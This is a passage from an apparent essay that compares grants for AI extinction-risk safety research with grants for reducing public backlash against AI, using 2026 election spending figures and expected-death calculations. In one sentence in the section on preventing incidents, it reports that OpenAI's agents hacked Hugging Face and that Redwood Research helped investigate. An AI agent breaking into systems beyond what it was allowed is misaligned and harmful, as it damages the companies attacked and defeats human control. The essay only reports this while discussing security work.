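| Long-term | 0.5% chance of extinction | 0.5% | 0.8% | Backlash |
| Long-term | Relinquishment loses a tenth of the future | 5% | 0.1% | Extinction |
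| Long-term | The future lasts 1,000 years on average | 5% | 1.1% | Extinction |

Here too, a backlash's effect on extinction risk can outweigh all its other effects. A change of one percentage point in that risk is worth 1% of the future, slightly more than the whole expected loss from relinquishment. A campaign that frightens the public and raises the chance of relinquishment by one percentage point would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 points to be worth running.

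### Who is already paying

Extinction could be a problem 23 times as large as public backlash and still be the worse use of the next $10 million, if enough other money is already being spent on it.

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* summarises a narrower count by CNBC, which found about $34 million from Leading the Future's network and $39 million from groups that want stronger safeguards in filings up to 20 October. The "hundreds of millions" in Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*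 is well above the two networks' combined spending.

So over half of this election money supported stricter rules, and much of that came from an AI company. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

The industry also pays to persuade the public directly. *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) reports that Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million in August. The group planned to spend the money on advertising, research and local organising, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Meta spent $6 million on television adverts for data centres, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in Futurism's *You Will Laugh Out Loud When You Hear What the Tech Industry*.

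AI safety work now gets much more money than Leading the Future, Build American AI and Meta's adverts, which add up to about $110 million. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* also expects about $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. With the other funders it lists, the total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, roughly sixteen times the $110 million.

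The backlash is the more neglected problem by this measure, but the measure is misleading, partly because the industry could easily spend more. Meta has committed $600 billion to data centres, and one data-centre executive told the *Financial Times* that companies spending tens of billions on construction should probably spend tens of millions on messaging.

Most of the industry's money also isn't spent on making regulation better aimed. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the network's main goal as a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. Such a framework could undo a badly drafted state ban, but also a useful law like California's. The industry's interests sometimes coincide with good policy. For example, Build American AI supports making data-centre companies pay their own infrastructure costs. But a philanthropist can't count on that, and should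 probably treat work on well-aimed rules as much more neglected than $110 million suggests.

### What $10 million would do

Suppose, again for illustration, that doubling the effort would solve 1% of either problem. By the 80,000 Hours formula, and counting only existing people, a safety grant of $10 million would avert

410 million × 0.01 × (10 ÷ 1,800) ≈ 23,000 deaths

and a grant of the same size to reduce the backlash would avert

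18 million × 0.01 × (10 ÷ 110) ≈ 16,000 deaths

One problem is 23 times as large as the other, but the benefit of one grant is only 1.4 times that of the other. If doubling the effort would solve 2% of the backlash, the backlash grant would have the larger benefit, at about 33,000.

If the backlash changes the risk of extinction, a grant to counter the backlash also changes that risk. In this table, the risk changes only if the ten-year delay happens.

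| Use of $10 million | Delay leaves extinction risk unchanged | Delay lowers it by one point | Delay raises it by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 23,000 deaths averted | 23,000 averted | 23,000 averted |
| Reducing the backlash | 16,000 averted | 6,000 caused | 39,000 averted |

The grant to counter the backlash could therefore do more good than the safety grant, do less, or cause harm, depending on a shift that nobody has measured. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer safety research when the two grants look about equally valuable.

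The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that doubling the effort solves 1% of each problem. The midterms suggest that political money often fails to buy the policy its donors want. Public First spent $15 million on one candidate in a New York primary, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, but he lost. Leading the Future won 41 of its 48 congressional contests, according to NDTV Profit, but many were in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on adverts for the Florida Republican Byron Donalds, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. By October its donors seemed discouraged. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it received no new donations in the previous quarter.

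On the safety side, people may now be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work and that it has more promising projects than people to carry them out. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that about 30 of Coefficient Giving's grant staff focus on AI safety, or roughly $33 million per person in 2026. Someone who could do that job well might add more by taking it than by donating $10 million. For someone choosing a career, the next unit of effort is a year of their work, so their ranking of priorities may differ from a donor's.

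### Five kinds of work

"Safety" and "backlash" are also too broad to describe what a grant pays for. Some work reduces both the risk of catastrophe and the chance of an overreaction.

| Work | Effect on the risk of catastrophe | Effect on overreaction | Where the two aims conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Lowers it if developers use the results | Little | Companies may launch sooner |
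| Drafting precise rules in advance | Lowers it if the rules pass | Lowers it | A weak rule may replace a stronger one |
| Preventing incidents | Lowers it somewhat | Lowers it | The public gets fewer warnings |
| Sharing benefits | Little | Lowers it somewhat | Payments may reduce pressure for safety rules |
| Correcting false claims | Little | Lowers it when the claims exaggerate harm | Accurate information may weaken support for useful laws |

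**Technical safety research** is the most direct way to prevent catastrophe. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation. A smaller donor could support something like the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that the UK AI Security Institute created. It usually gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

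Better alignment doesn't reduce noise or electricity bills, so a town would still have those reasons to refuse a data centre. It can also bring a dangerous launch forward. If a company will launch a system once the risk falls below 10%, a technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 9% may lead it to launch at once, even though everyone else would be safer if it waited for the risk to fall further.

**Drafting precise rules in advance** serves both aims more clearly. After an accident, legislators under pressure are likely to use whatever draft already exists, and if the only one is a ban on data centres, they may pass that. A good draft would define the systems it covers by what they can do, describe the test they have to pass, and state when a halt ends.

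Congress will soon have members who could use such a draft. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who designed two of the most sweeping state AI laws, both won House seats. Passing a federal bill would still be hard. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a determined opponent can block or dilute a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass it. Part of the money should therefore go to drafts that states or regulators could adopt.

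**Preventing incidents** protects people from harm now and removes a common cause of panic. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares AI with electric power in the 1880s, when fires and electrocutions frightened the public and cities debated giving it up. Testing laboratories and wiring codes made electricity safe enough to keep. Zaremba runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, so he has a reason to favour a comparison in which the technology survives, but the programme's plan to help organisations that can't afford good cyberdefences is sensible whether or not the comparison holds.

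Ordinary security work won't stop a superintelligence, but some of the same skills apply. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Small accidents can warn a society before a large one, so preventing them could leave people complacent, but it would be wrong to let people come to harm as a warning, and investigators can provide much of the same warning by publishing reports of near misses.

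**Sharing benefits** is the best choice for someone who wants to be confident of helping people alive today. The Gates Foundation and Anthropic have committed $200 million to programmes that use AI to screen possible vaccines and to support health workers and farmers, mainly in poorer countries, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). However, few of the people helped are American voters, so these programmes will probably do little to reduce American hostility to AI.

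Cash for people at home might do more, though it has limits. In a $60 million study by OpenResearch, which Sam Altman launched, about a thousand Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They had more freedom to decide about work and housing, but the money didn't solve problems such as chronic illness or unaffordable homes. Payments can also conflict with safety if a company offers them in exchange for weaker oversight, because they can make a household better off without reducing its risk of catastrophe.

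**Correcting false claims** takes little effort, but it doesn't always reduce opposition. Residents are less likely to overreact once they know a data centre won't dry up their wells, but they have a better reason to refuse it if they learn it will create few jobs. *People Hate Data Centers, so the Industry Is Spending Millions to Rebrand* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Meta counts more than 400 operational jobs at its site in Altoona, Iowa, where the local casino employs nearly 1,000 residents. Greg LeRoy, who studies business subsidies, found that states had given developers well over $1 million for every permanent data-centre job.

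The industry is unlikely to pay for findings like LeRoy's, and some of its claims about public support need checking. Build American AI advertises more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on adverts to collect their details, or about a dollar a name.

Of the five options, the case for drafting rules and preventing incidents depends least on whether one fears extinction or overreaction more. Someone who is confident that the risk of extinction is well above the break-even level, and that research can reduce it, still has good reason to put technical work first.

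### Made-up inputs

The obvious objection is that anyone can get the answer they want by choosing the inputs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Congress seriously considers a law on advanced AI in the next few years. A $10 million drafting project raises the chance that it then passes a good one from 20% to 30%, and that law would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.5%. The project would avert

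0.30 × 0.10 × 0.005 × 8.2 billion = 1.23 million deaths

or more than 50 times as many as the safety grant. None of these inputs looks outrageous, but together they give an answer that should make a funder suspicious. If several other groups would have written an equally good draft, the extra benefit might be close to zero.

This objection weakens break-even points less than it weakens totals. A funder can judge that the chance of extinction is above 0.22% without knowing whether it is 2% or 10%. But break-even points don't make the comparison between grants reliable, because that comparison depends on how much of each problem extra effort would solve, and nobody knows that even roughly.

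### Risks that rise and fall together

The calculations so far also treat the chance of a backlash and the danger of AI as independent, which they probably aren't. If AI is dangerous, there will be more accidents, and accidents make the public hostile.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous, there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a backlash that causes the ten-year delay. If it is safe, there is no chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the delay. The average chances are still 5% for extinction and 30% for the delay. Now suppose the delay cuts any risk of extinction by a tenth.

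The backlash does slightly more good than harm once we account for most delays happening when AI is dangerous. In those cases, a delay cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, which saves 82 million lives. The chance that AI is dangerous and the delay happens is 25%, so the expected saving is 20.5 million lives, more than the 18 million lost. Using only the averages makes the backlash look harmful, because a delay then cuts the risk from 5% to 4.5%, which saves 41 million lives, and multiplying by the 30% chance of a delay gives an expected saving of only 12.3 million. The averages are the same in both cases.

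Safety funding may also depend on how well AI companies do financially. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall That Has Nonprofits*. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, expects the next wave of safety money to depend on AI companies' stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted thought 10% was, if anything, too low. A backlash severe enough to cause such a fall would shrink safety budgets too. Another person suggested that this might not matter much, because safety money would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That argument is reasonable if the technology has hit a limit, but not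 if investors have lost confidence while research continues.

### Harms that a death count leaves out

These totals leave out people who lose their careers to AI and people who live under governments that use AI to watch everyone. A funder could convert such harms into years of healthy life. If a million people lost their work and each lost a fifth of the value of their next five years, the loss would be a million years. But the funder would have to make up the one-fifth figure, and some people would reject the conversion because they think a surveillance state wrongs its citizens even if most of them live comfortably.

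Consent is even harder to convert. Suppose a deceptive advertising campaign would prevent a harmful ban and save 20,000 lives in expectation. A funder could subtract something for the deception and run the campaign anyway if the total stayed positive. Or the funder could refuse to deceive people whatever the total, and use the calculation only to choose among honest projects. The second approach fits better with a town's right to make its own decision, and it also protects the funder from acting on an estimate that may be badly wrong. But if the estimate is right, refusing to run the campaign means 20,000 more deaths in expectation.
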